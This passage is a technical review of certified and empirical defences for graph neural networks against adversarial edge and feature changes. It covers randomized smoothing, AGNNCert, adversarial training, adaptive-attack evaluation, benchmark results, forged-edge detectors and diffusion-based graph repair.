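The insertion probability is hard to choose, because even $p_+=0.01$ gives each node in Cora-ML about 28 random new neighbours. Bojchevski and colleagues warn that this much noise destroys the graph's structure. In a test that combined edge and feature changes, they used $p_+=0.00002$ and $p_-=0.4$ for the edges.

Such a low insertion probability keeps the graph usable but makes insertions very hard to certify. At those settings, the majority rule needs a clean vote share of 99.998% to cover a single inserted edge. Even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies is not enough, because it only shows, at 5% significance, that the share is above about 99.997%. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million copies and still found insertions the hardest changes to certify. They concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to edge changes.

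Guarantees are easier to obtain for changes to words than for changes to edges. When words in the binary features were randomly deleted with probability $p_-=0.6$ and added with probability $p_+=0.01$, the guarantees for a GCN covered an average of 10.0 deleted words or 3.4 added ones. When every entry was flipped with the same probability, 0.1, they covered an average of only 2.0 deleted or 2.0 added words.

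### Certified accuracy on Citeseer

Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly and for which the prediction is guaranteed not to change within a stated budget. Gosch and colleagues measured it for their adversarially trained models, using the worked example's noise probabilities, 100,000 samples and a 5% significance level. The second column below gives the clean vote share needed under the majority rule, calculated as above, and the other columns give certified accuracy on Citeseer.

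| Edge changes covered | Vote share needed | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD | GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38.3% | 56.2% | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| 1 deletion | 69.7% | 25.2% | 52.0% | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| 1 insertion | 82.5% | 15.6% | 50.2% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 5 deletions | 95.9% | 4.8% | 46.1% | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| 2 insertions | 98.6% | 1.9% | 44.4% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
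| 3 insertions | 99.0% | 1.7% | 44.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| 4 insertions | 99.9% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

With three inserted edges, the ordinary GCN has a certified accuracy of 1.7%, while the adversarially trained GPRGNN has about 70%. Much of this gap comes from the architecture. Switching to GPRGNN with ordinary training adds 42.4 percentage points, and adversarial training with pseudo-labels adds another 25 to 27. A GCN given the same adversarial training with LR-BCD reaches only 12.4%.

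The GCN's low score is mostly due to the noise. Without smoothing, it classified 72.0% of the test papers correctly, but its certified accuracy is 38.3% even when the attacker changes nothing. In a graph of 2,110 papers, these settings give each paper about 21 random neighbours and remove 60% of its real ones, so a model can only do well if it depends little on individual links.

A network that ignores the links always has a vote share of 100%, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy for any number of edge changes. This probably helps explain the last column. GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD relies mainly on each node's own features and loses only 0.8 points between no changes and four insertions, while the version trained with LR-BCD uses the neighbourhood more and loses 4.4 points.

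The same ranking appears on the other two datasets. For three insertions, the PR-BCD version leads 74.8% to 67.5% on Cora and 79.0% to 74.1% on Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues don't include a network without edges in these comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the certified accuracy depends on the graph.

The four-paper graph shows why smoothing at these settings favours features. Paper 1's own words are tied between the classes, so its class depends on its link to paper 2. That link survives in only 40% of the noisy copies, and paper 1 has no neighbours in 59% of them, so the link can't give class N a majority.

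### The knowledge a defender still needs

The guarantee holds for every attack algorithm, including ones designed against the smoothed model by someone who knows all its weights. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which algorithm the attacker uses, one of the five kinds of prior knowledge, but still has to know what the attacker can change and roughly how much.

The guarantee covers only the parts of the graph that receive noise, so adding noise to edges alone doesn't protect against changes to features such as words. Bojchevski and colleagues cover both by adding noise to edges and features together, with separate probabilities and budgets for each. In their test on Cora-ML, the combined guarantees were slightly weaker than those for one type of change.

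The defender doesn't have to fix the budget before training, since the same votes can be checked against any number of edge insertions and deletions. But the defender does have to choose the noise probabilities first, and these limit the budgets for which a guarantee is possible. If an attacker makes more changes than the guarantee covers, the prediction may or may not change.

The guarantee covers three insertions in the whole graph, wherever the attacker puts them, a small number compared with the budgets in other tests. In the LR-BCD test on Citeseer with a 25% budget, the attacker could make at least 26 changes. Certified accuracy and accuracy under that attack therefore measure different things, even though both are about 70% for GPRGNN.

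The guarantee also holds only for a fixed base model, so it covers evasion attacks but not poisoning. The model can still be over-robust, because the guarantee is only that its prediction won't change.

### AGNNCert: votes without random noise

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces the random copies with a fixed division of the graph. It assigns each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs using a hash function, which turns the edge's two node numbers into a seemingly random but repeatable number. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features. The GNN classifies the target node in each subgraph, and the most common class becomes the final prediction.

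Adding or deleting an edge affects only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. Each changed vote can narrow the gap between the top two classes by up to two. If the winner has 300 votes out of 400 and the runner-up has 60, the prediction is therefore safe against 120 edge changes, or 119 if the runner-up would win a tie. The guarantee is certain because the method uses no sampling. It holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, because each edge still reaches only one subgraph.

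The method also covers changed features and added or deleted nodes, in any combination with edge changes. In the edge-based division, changing a node uses as much of the budget as changing all its edges. In the four-paper graph, rewriting paper 2 counts as three changes because it has three neighbours. A second division treats each edge as two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. Rewriting paper 2 then counts as one change, as does adding a node with any number of edges.

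Li and Wang say that all but one of the earlier guarantees cover only one type of change. This understates the 2020 method, which already covered changes to edges and features together. Li and Wang's guarantee is new in that it also covers added and deleted nodes, and holds with certainty.

They report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification with 200 changes, far more than smoothing covers. This needs at least 400 subgraphs, since $T$ votes can never guarantee more than $T/2$ changes. (They give 30 as the default $T$ for node classification and 300 for classifying whole graphs, but the running times suggest the reverse.)

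With so many subgraphs, the votes depend very little on the links. A paper in Citeseer has 2.8 neighbours on average, so a typical paper has no neighbours in about 397 of the 400 subgraphs, and the GNN has to classify it there from its own words. A network without edges is immune to edge changes, and the guarantee is large for much the same reason. Accuracy drops little where the features are informative. In Li and Wang's tests with a GCN as the base model, the edge-based version scored 65% on Citeseer and 81% on Pubmed without an attack, compared with 66% and 86% for the plain GCN.

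The edge-based version needs a moderate amount of computation at test time and a large amount in training. The table compares it with a plain GCN and with Bi-RS, a smoothing method that draws 50,000 samples to defend against attacks that add nodes.

| Time in seconds | GCN | AGNNCert | Bi-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, one training epoch | 0.03 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Citeseer, testing | 0.01 | 8.4 | 1,943 |
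| Pubmed, one training epoch | 0.12 | 110.6 | 117.6 |
| Pubmed, testing | 0.02 | 44.9 | 60,589 |

For comparison, Bojchevski and colleagues needed just under 25 minutes to certify all the test nodes of Cora-ML with a million samples, or about 0.54 seconds per node. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, AGNNCert with 80 subgraphs raised the time per training epoch from 3.2 to 287 seconds and the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds. Accuracy fell from 72% to 68%.

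Like smoothing, AGNNCert is designed for attacks made after training, and Li and Wang warn that a poisoned model could weaken its guarantees. The guarantees also don't cover changes to the target node's own features. The proofs rely on a node without links being unable to influence other nodes, but the target's features appear in all $T$ subgraphs, so changing them can change every vote at once. Li and Wang's example of an attacker is a fake user who edits their profile to avoid detection, and the guarantees don't cover that edit when the model classifies that user.

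## Testing against attacks the training did not use

DropEdge, feature noise and adversarial training don't guarantee robustness unless the defender adds smoothing, so the evidence for them comes from attacks that people have tried. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that attacks give only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, while certificates give a lower limit. A test that repeats the alterations used in training is also easy for the model to pass. A useful test therefore moves step by step away from those alterations.

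### A test in six stages

The test nodes should be absent from the training graph so that the model can't do well by memorizing them. Before the first attack, the defender fixes all the model's settings and prepares two other models for comparison. One has the same architecture, tuning and pseudo-labels but trains without feature noise or dropped edges, which isolates their effect. The other ignores the graph's edges, which shows whether the defended model still benefits from using them.

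The middle column below uses a model trained on LR-BCD attacks with a budget of 20% as its example.

| Stage | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | No attack | The training budget is too large, or the model has stopped using its edges |
| 2. The training attack | LR-BCD at 20%, on new nodes | The search during training was too weak, or the model memorised the training graph |
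| 3. A larger budget | LR-BCD at 30% and 50% | The protection ends near the training budget |
| 4. Another algorithm | A greedy or evolutionary search with the same limits | The model resists one algorithm's choices, not the whole perturbation set |
| 5. Another kind of change | Altered words or injected nodes | The protection doesn't extend beyond edge changes |
| 6. An adaptive attack | A search that uses the model's weights and every detail of the defence | The earlier stages overstated the robustness |

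In stage 2, the attack should search for longer than it did in training. If the model withstands a 20-step attack but not a 400-step one, it has learned to resist a poor approximation of the worst case.

Every model loses accuracy in stage 3, but a sudden drop just past the training budget is a warning sign. Damage that stops growing as the attack budget rises is also suspicious. Either the attack's search is stuck or the model does not use the graph's edges, and a comparison with the edge-free model helps show which.

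Stage 4 should include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. If it does more harm than the gradient attack at the same budget, the gradients are misleading and the results of stages 2 and 3 overstate the model's robustness.

A model may fail in stage 5 because the defender left a threat out of the perturbation set, or because training against one kind of change made another kind more effective. In the four-paper graph, suppose an attacker can edit only paper 3, lowering its "neuron" entry by $t$ and raising its "theorem" entry by the same amount. A single GCN layer gives half its weight to the paper's own words, so the margin is $0.854-t$ and the prediction flips at $t=0.854$. A model that ignores the edges has a margin of $1-2t$ and flips at $t=0.5$. Edge changes cannot affect this model, but a smaller edit to the paper's words can fool it. An adversarially trained GPRGNN that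 relies on each node's own features could have the same weakness.

The adaptive attack in stage 6 depends on the defence:

- **DropEdge and adversarial training** leave an ordinary GNN at test time, with no filter to get round. A gradient attack on the final weights is already adaptive in the basic sense. The attacker can still try other losses, step sizes and starting points, and changes that worked against similar models.
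- **Noise at inference** makes each gradient depend on one random draw. The attacker should average gradients over many draws and measure the damage on new ones.
- **DropCONN** never keeps an edge between nodes that share no words. The attacker should search only among pairs that share some.

At each attack budget, the defender should report the worst result across attacks, not the average. If the attacks target one node at a time, a node counts as robust only if it is still classified correctly under every attack. Two attacks that each leave 70% of nodes correctly classified could together leave as few as 40%.

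### Training on one edge attack and testing on another

Gosch and colleagues ran a small version of this test on Citeseer. They trained one GPRGNN with LR-BCD and another with PR-BCD, then attacked each model with both algorithms at a budget of 25%. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Training attack | Tested with LR-BCD | Tested with PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| LR-BCD | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| PR-BCD | 68.5% | 64.3% |

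Against each attack, the model trained on it does better than the model trained on the other, by 1.6 points for LR-BCD and 3.4 points for PR-BCD. These gaps amount to roughly three and seven test papers. With standard errors of up to four points, neither gap is clear evidence that the choice of training attack matters. Counting the papers on which the two models disagree would be a more sensitive comparison.

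The LR-BCD model's fall from 70.1% to 60.9% is larger than the errors. The unfamiliar attack accounts for at most 5.0 of those 9.2 points, because the model trained on PR-BCD also loses 4.2 points under that attack. PR-BCD has no local budgets and can do more damage to any model.

Any graph that LR-BCD may produce is one that PR-BCD may produce too, so the 60.9% is the only result in the table for a model attacked with perturbations outside the set used in its training. The model that scored 68.5% faced a more tightly constrained version of the attack it was trained on. It still beat a GPRGNN trained with pseudo-labels alone, which scored 63.7% under LR-BCD, by 4.8 points. Training with LR-BCD itself gave a gain of 6.4 points.

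These results are encouraging for a defender who expects edge changes but doesn't know exactly how the attacker will choose them. They provide little evidence about other kinds of change, because both attacks alter edges and follow the same kind of gradient. The test falls somewhere between stages 3 and 4.

### What adaptive attacks did to earlier defences

As of 2022, researchers had tested almost all GNN defences with attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven to represent them, usually the most cited. They then built a separate attack for each of the seven and gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the weights and the defence.

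They describe the work in six steps:

1. Understand how the defence works.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses, for example by trying every possible single edge change and keeping the most harmful one.
3. Launch a gradient attack, starting with a fast one and moving on to stronger ones.
4. Replace or remove any part of the defence that blocks the gradients.
5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger.
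6. Tune the attack's own settings.

The fourth step only affects the search. The final measurement uses the complete defence.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, fails the fifth step. Suppose a two-class model gives one node's true class a probability of 0.4, so the prediction is already wrong. Lowering that probability to 0.01 adds 3.69 to the loss without changing the prediction. Lowering another node's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 causes a new error but adds only 0.41. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore make the first change rather than the second.

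SVD-GCN shows how much the fourth step can matter. Its low-rank filter removes most of the edges that an ordinary attack adds and makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues approximated the filter by keeping the clean graph's low-rank version fixed and weighting each new edge by how well it fits the graph's main patterns. This gave the search usable gradients and steered it towards edges that the filter would keep. On Cora-ML, the adaptive attacks cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% and 9% in two of the four settings tested.

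Another defence, ProGNN, seemed to withstand poisoning because the harmful edges worked only if the defender retrained with the attacker's random seed. Optimising the edges against several models with different seeds removed this apparent protection.

All seven defences, including GRAND, lost a large part of the robustness that earlier papers had reported. Most were little or no more robust than an undefended GCN, and some were less robust. Attacks on the whole test set could change up to 5% of edges for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning. Attacks on a single node could make up to as many changes as the node had neighbours.

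Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study, partly because its gains seemed to come from pseudo-labels. Their results therefore give reason to distrust weak tests, but they are not evidence that adversarial training fails.

They also published their attacked graphs as a first check for new defences. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection contains 2,700 graphs, and uses some of them to test defences for prompt tuning. Prompt tuning freezes a GNN trained on other data and learns small additions to the input features for the new task. Song and colleagues chose graphs that target SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. With five labelled nodes per class, the better of their two methods, in its strongest configuration, scored between 63% and 66% in all eight tests.

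Song and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but the graphs are adaptive only to the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed them to break. For a new method, they belong in stage 4. On Citeseer, Song and colleagues' method scored higher on the attacked graphs than on a clean graph, where it reached 59.7%. The two experiments may use different versions of the dataset, but the results show no sign that the attacks hurt the model. The method takes its pseudo-labels from a network that ignores edges, so an attack designed for it would probably have to change features as well as edges. A new model needs more work if it fails on the published graphs, and even if it passes, it still has to be tested against an attack designed for it.

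### The 2026 benchmark

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues covers more models and attacks, with less effort on each defence. It involved 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to tune the models. Each attack made one to five changes per target.

GNNGuard, which prunes links between dissimilar nodes, was the strongest defence on the three citation networks. Attacks caused it to misclassify 5.5% of the targets with one change and 17.6% with five, averaged over evasion and poisoning. GRAND is second in the main text, with 20.3% and 40.9%. In the appendix, second place goes to RUNG, which reduces the weight of links between nodes with very different features, with 18.8% and 33.2%. RUNG has no result on Pubmed because it exceeded the time limit, so its averages and GRAND's cover different datasets. GRAND and RUNG are practically tied for evasion with one change on Cora and Citeseer.

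The appendix also has results for NoisyGNN. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one evasion change, averaged over the seven attacks, so lower is better for the defender. The first row averages the benchmark's separate results for a plain GCN.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
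| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Noise injection almost halved the rate on Pubmed and helped slightly on Cora. On Citeseer it made no clear difference, and on the two heterophilic graphs the noisy model did much worse than the plain GCN. The noise may not be the only cause of these differences, because the benchmark tried 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN and only 36 for NoisyGNN. The network sizes, learning rates and dropout rates listed for NoisyGNN account for all 36, so the noise scale seems to have stayed at one value, which the paper doesn't give.

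GRAND and RUNG have low misclassification rates on the heterophilic graphs, which means that the attacks failed there. One passage in the appendix misreads these low rates as a sign that the defences fail on those graphs.

A model can still have a low rate without being robust. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so a model that assigned every node to the same class would score 0%. GNNGuard similarly scored 0.0 on Chameleon because it removed every edge in the graph, which left the attacker nothing to change. Stage 1 and the comparison with an edge-free model guard against mistaking such scores for robustness.

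#### A naive attack beats six optimised ones

The benchmark's most useful result for this kind of testing concerns its naive attack, L1D-RND, which decides at random at each step whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose surroundings have the largest feature values.

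L1D-RND was the most effective attack against GRAND in 26 of 30 comparisons on the citation networks. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets misclassified under evasion attacks.

| Attack | GCN, 1 change | GRAND, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GRAND, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 12.7 | 63.7 | 51.7 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 13.7 | 59.2 | 29.3 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 72.0 |

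GRAND looks clearly better than the undefended GCN under Nettack and PGD, but the naive attack harms it more than twice as much as it harms the GCN. With one change, the worst of the seven attacks makes GRAND misclassify 34.1% of targets and the GCN 32.1%. GRAND gives no protection on that measure, although its average in the previous table is ten points better.

Ngo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the naive attack's success. Links to nodes with many neighbours may distort the information that reaches the target, and defences may be designed for the kind of edges that optimised attacks choose. The first reason has some support, since L1D-RND beat purely random changes against GRAND by an average of 13.4 points, and a version that only adds edges was often the most harmful. The optimised attacks also chose their edges using a different model, usually a GCN, rather than GRAND, so poor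 transfer may explain part of the naive attack's success.

#### Targets, tuning and missing attacks

The choice of targets can change the results as much as a defence does. Three of the attacks made undefended models misclassify 88% of Cora nodes with one neighbour but only 18% of those with 15, averaged over the models. Including nodes chosen for their degree lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average, and by 26 points for PR-BCD with three changes against a GCN on Pubmed. A defence tested mainly on well-connected nodes will look better than one tested on nodes with few neighbours, such as new accounts, so evaluations should report results for the two groups separately.

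Tuning the models on clean validation data, instead of using fixed settings, changed the attacks' success rates by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19 points in individual cases. Tuned models were usually more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but some were more robust on Pubmed. If a defended model beats an untuned GCN by five points, the whole gain may therefore come from its settings.

The benchmark leaves out attacks built to defeat each defence. It includes a version of PR-BCD that uses the defended model's own gradients, and the results differ only marginally from those of the version that attacks a substitute model. This covers Mujkanovic and colleagues' third step but not the fourth, in which the attacker works around the part of the defence that blocks gradients. GNNGuard came first in the benchmark, but it was also among the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness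 to adaptive attacks. Its ranking is good evidence that it resists attackers who don't know about the defence, but much weaker evidence that it resists those who do.

Ngo and colleagues also exclude adversarial training, because it needs a clean graph, which is usually unavailable under poisoning. That reason doesn't apply to the evasion half of their experiments, where every model trains on clean data. Their comparison, the largest so far, therefore includes random perturbation training, through GRAND and NoisyGNN, but not worst-case training.

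### Stronger attacks on an intrusion detector

Unlike most citation networks, computer networks have real attackers. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) trained a GNN detector on mild changes and tested it on more severe ones. Each node is an endpoint in the network, and each edge is a recorded connection that the GNN labels as harmless or malicious. An attacker who controls a machine inside the network can open harmless connections to other machines to make the malicious traffic's surroundings look more ordinary.

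The training has two phases:

1. Train on the clean graph for 100 epochs.
2. Train for another 100 epochs with extra edges. To make one, copy a harmless connection and move both its ends to nodes with very few connections. Keep the original connection and the copy's traffic data, such as duration and size. Increase the number of extra edges every 20 epochs, up to five times the starting level.

The program trains the model on random perturbations, concentrated on poorly connected nodes. Galli and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the program never searches for edges that raise the model's loss.

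The tests used traffic from five botnets and eight other kinds of attack. The largest gain was for the Menti botnet when the attacker added harmless connections. Averaged over the attack strengths (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 added connections), the detection rate rose from 2.7% for the ordinary detector to 92.6% for the hardened one. Both detected all Menti traffic in the test when there was no attack, so the 2.7% must leave out the unattacked case, which would have raised the average to at least 17%. An average of 2.7% over five strengths means that a single added connection cut the ordinary detector's rate to 13.5% or less.

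Training for robustness did not reduce accuracy on clean traffic. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on one dataset and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other.

Galli and colleagues conclude that training on low-intensity changes protects against more severe ones. The evidence of protection is convincing for several of the threats, but the intensities used in training and testing are hard to compare. The training level controls how many connections the program copies across the whole graph, whereas the test counts the connections that an attacker adds. Measuring both in the same way could show where the protection ends. The attack results also give only detection rates, so they don't show whether the hardened detector raises more false alarms during an attack.

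The tests only partly cover changes that the training did not use. Adding harmless connections is close to the changes simulated in training. The attacker could also open malicious connections, but opening many of them often made the attack easier to detect. Adding new nodes had little effect on even the ordinary detector until there were more than 100 of them, so resisting this attack is weak evidence that the training helps. According to the paper, adversarial training is "generally effective only against predictable attacks that resemble the generated examples".

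No attacker in the study knew about the defence. An attacker who did could direct the extra connections to the busiest machines in the network. The training edges never involve those machines, and the naive attack was so effective against GRAND because it added links to well-connected nodes.

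## Methods meant to need less knowledge of the attack

Besides training the classifier on altered graphs, a defender who can't predict the attack can use a separate program to detect and delete forged edges, or to repair the whole graph, before the GNN processes it. The defender can also train one model to resist several kinds of attack.

### Why the original label can be wrong

Li and colleagues turned to detection because adversarial training on edges can keep a node's old label after its correct class has changed. A comparison with images shows why. For images, adversarial training minimises

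$$\mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big),$$

where $p$ gives the true class probabilities and $p_\theta$ the model's. The maximum is inside the average, so every image has its own small budget and almost always keeps its class. For edges, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\max_{A'\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_i\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x_i,S_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x_i,S'_i)\big),$$

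where $S_i$ is the neighbourhood of node $i$ and $S'_i$ is the altered one. All nodes now share one budget, and the search can spend most of it on a few of them.

Suppose the search in the four-paper graph may change two edges. It can replace paper 1's link to paper 2 with a link to paper 4, which gives paper 1 the scores (0.500, 0.908). A real theory paper with the same words and links would give the model the same input, but training labels that input N.

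The argument applies to global budgets. Li and colleagues accept that a limit for each node would also address the problem, and the local budgets in LR-BCD set such a limit. Li and colleagues don't measure how often training produces wrong labels in practice.

### Detectors trained on forged edges

Noise in an image blends into the picture, but a forged edge is a separate item that a program can delete once it recognises it. Li and colleagues' method, GOOD-AT, works as follows:

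1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and freeze it.
2. Attack the clean graph with PGD.
3. Describe each edge by joining four lists of numbers: the GCN's outputs for both endpoints on the attacked graph, and both endpoints' original features.
4. Train a small neural network, the detector, to separate the edges that PGD inserted from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 5 to 20 detectors. PGD draws its final edges at random, so each detector trains on different examples.
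6. At test time, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, and run the GCN on the remaining graph.

Step 6 could delete many genuine edges. If 20 independent detectors each flagged 0.5% of them, together they would remove almost 10%. The detectors are not independent, however, and clean accuracy on Cora was slightly higher with 20 detectors (85.3%) than with five (84.5%).

The method also did well on new nodes (the inductive setting). When PGD changed 10% of the edges, its accuracy was 76.0% on Cora and 69.2% on Citeseer, compared with 59.3% and 49.8% for a plain GCN.

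Li and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks that have full access to the detectors. The resampling attack runs ordinary PGD, then discards any edge a detector flags and samples a replacement. The penalty attack adds the detectors' average output to the loss, so the search avoids suspicious edges. The table gives accuracy on Cora in the transductive setting.

| Edges changed | Plain GCN, PGD | GOOD-AT, PGD | GOOD-AT, resampling | GOOD-AT, penalty |
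|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

Edges that get past the detectors damage a plain GCN less than ordinary PGD edges do. Li and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that this trade-off is general: more harmful edges differ more from genuine ones and are therefore easier to detect. They also describe the evasive edges as ineffective even against a plain GCN, which is too strong, since those edges still lower its accuracy by about nine points at a 15% budget.

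A stronger attack may exist. The penalty attack takes the detectors into account throughout its search, yet it does less damage than the simple filter at every budget, which suggests it was poorly tuned. Neither attack tries to make the detectors delete genuine edges, which may be possible because the detectors take GCN outputs as input and the attacker can influence those outputs. The results also vary between experiments. Another test of GOOD-AT with 20 detectors gives 76.8% under ordinary PGD at 15%, about the same as the 76.5% under the adaptive attack here.

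Li and colleagues use a different defence against poisoning, which trains the model on confidently pseudo-labelled test nodes as well and cuts the links between training and test nodes. They chose it because, on Cora, about 99% of the edges that Metattack changes at a 5% budget touch a training node. An attacker can respond by spreading the changes evenly, but this weakened Metattack at a 20% budget, leaving a plain GCN with 66.8% accuracy instead of 60.3%. Li and colleagues report this attack's effect only on the plain GCN, so their results don't show how well their defence would withstand it.

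### Do the detectors depend on PGD?

The detectors learn from PGD's edges, so they might detect only PGD's edges. Li and colleagues also tested them against PR-BCD and GR-BCD. With 15% of edges changed on Cora, accuracy was 82.0% and 83.2% respectively, compared with 81.6% under PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that different attacks produce similar edges because a graph offers far fewer possible changes than an image.

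This shows that the detectors also work against other attack algorithms, but all three attacks use gradients. The naive attack that badly harmed GRAND by linking targets to well-connected nodes would be a better test. GOOD-AT also does not cover feature changes. It replaces a hand-picked property of clean graphs with a learned one, but the defender must still supply the other four kinds of prior knowledge.

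A detector can also work without attack examples. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) describes a test that still needs clean data. It learns how clean representations are distributed and flags those that are unusually rare or unusually typical. The second case matters because an attacker who tries hard to look normal can produce representations that are too typical. Detection was near perfect on low-dimensional continuous representations, even against an adaptive attacker, but weak on high-dimensional text embeddings.

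### Repair by adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise step by step. Luo and colleagues train one on clean graphs. Their method, DiffSP, adds noise to an attacked graph to hide the forged edges, then removes the noise, ideally without restoring those edges.

For each pair of nodes, the noise leaves the pair linked or unlinked as it was with probability $\bar\alpha$. Otherwise it redraws the pair, with the graph's overall rate of links as the probability of a link. On Cora with $\bar\alpha=0.5$, this deletes about 2,710 of the 5,429 edges and inserts about as many, so the graph stays sparse.

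The same noise everywhere would also damage the parts that the attacker left alone. DiffSP therefore estimates how suspicious each node is from its local intrinsic dimensionality:

$$\Gamma_i=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance from node $i$ to the $j$th closest node, measured between their hidden features in the trained GNN. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give $\Gamma_i=1.4$, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high value means the nearest nodes are all about equally far away, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that an attack has pushed the node out of its usual region. The product $\Gamma_i\Gamma_j$ is the score for the pair $i,j$, and pairs with higher scores get more steps of noise and denoising.

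Denoising creates another problem. At each step, a neural network predicts the clean graph and the program samples a slightly less noisy one. The result could be a perfectly plausible graph that is not the one the attacker started from. Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by steering each step towards the attacked graph $G_{\text{adv}}$, which they assume differs from the clean one in only a few edges. They do this by increasing

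$$I(\hat G_{t-1};G_{\text{adv}}\mid\hat G_t)=H(\hat G_{t-1}\mid\hat G_t)-H(\hat G_{t-1}\mid\hat G_t,G_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the graph with $t$ steps of noise left and $H$ measures uncertainty. The quantity is large when the attacked graph helps to predict the next step.

Too much steering brings the attack back, so Luo and colleagues want to weaken the steering as the graph gets cleaner. Their printed update seems to strengthen it instead, because it divides the steering strength by $1-\bar\alpha$, which shrinks towards zero as the noise disappears. The update also subtracts the gradient, which would lower the quantity that the method is supposed to raise. Both points are worth checking against the published code before implementing DiffSP.

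### Results of diffusion repair

The next table compares DiffSP with Xu and colleagues' adversarial training. The MinMax attack changed 10% of the edges, and the DICE attack changed 20%. In the Photo graph, edges link Amazon products that customers often buy together.

| Dataset and attack | Plain GCN | Adversarial training | DiffSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, MinMax | 59.9% | 63.4% | 75.0% |
| Cora, DICE | 69.6% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
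| Citeseer, MinMax | 52.1% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Photo, MinMax | 73.1% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Photo, DICE | 84.6% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

DiffSP leads by a wide margin in two rows and nearly ties with adversarial training in two others. On Photo under DICE, it does slightly worse than no defence. Luo and colleagues explain that DICE and random insertions add many edges that look plausible, which can mislead the repair.

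These node tests are transductive, so the diffusion model could restore some clean edges from memory. The tests on whole graphs avoid this because the test graphs are new. In one, each graph links people who worked on films together, and the model must predict whether the films are action or romance. After PR-BCD changed 20% of the edges, DiffSP scored 74.1% and a plain GCN 50.9%. A diffusion model trained on a related film dataset scored 73.9%.

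### The label "prior-free"

The film result shows that a defender can sometimes use clean graphs of a similar kind instead of a clean copy of the attacked graph. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) presents another diffusion-based defence and also cites the similarity between graphs of the same type as a reason its model works across datasets. But a company with a single payment network that outsiders have edited for years may have no clean graph at all.

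DiffSP covers only edge changes, relies on the dimensionality score, and assumes that the attack is small enough for the attacked graph to be a useful guide. Because it makes these assumptions but does not need to know the attack algorithm, "algorithm-free" would be more accurate than "prior-free". Luo and colleagues report no attack aimed at the repair step. An adaptive attacker could look for plausible edges that keep the dimensionality score low, and the results under DICE suggest that this might work.

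*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not need a clean graph. It trains a diffusion model on the attacked graph and uses it to generate extra labelled nodes with their own edges, without removing any forged edges. On Citeseer, adding 785 edges reduces the forged ones from 25% of the original edge count to about 20.6% of the enlarged count. To avoid copying the attack, the generator is trained to ignore unreliable edges and favour low-rank representations. The method therefore still relies on an assumed property of clean graphs, low rank, which is one of the assumptions Luo and colleagues set out to avoid. Wang and colleagues describe the gains over a strong existing defence as modest but consistent, and their evaluation includes adaptive attacks.

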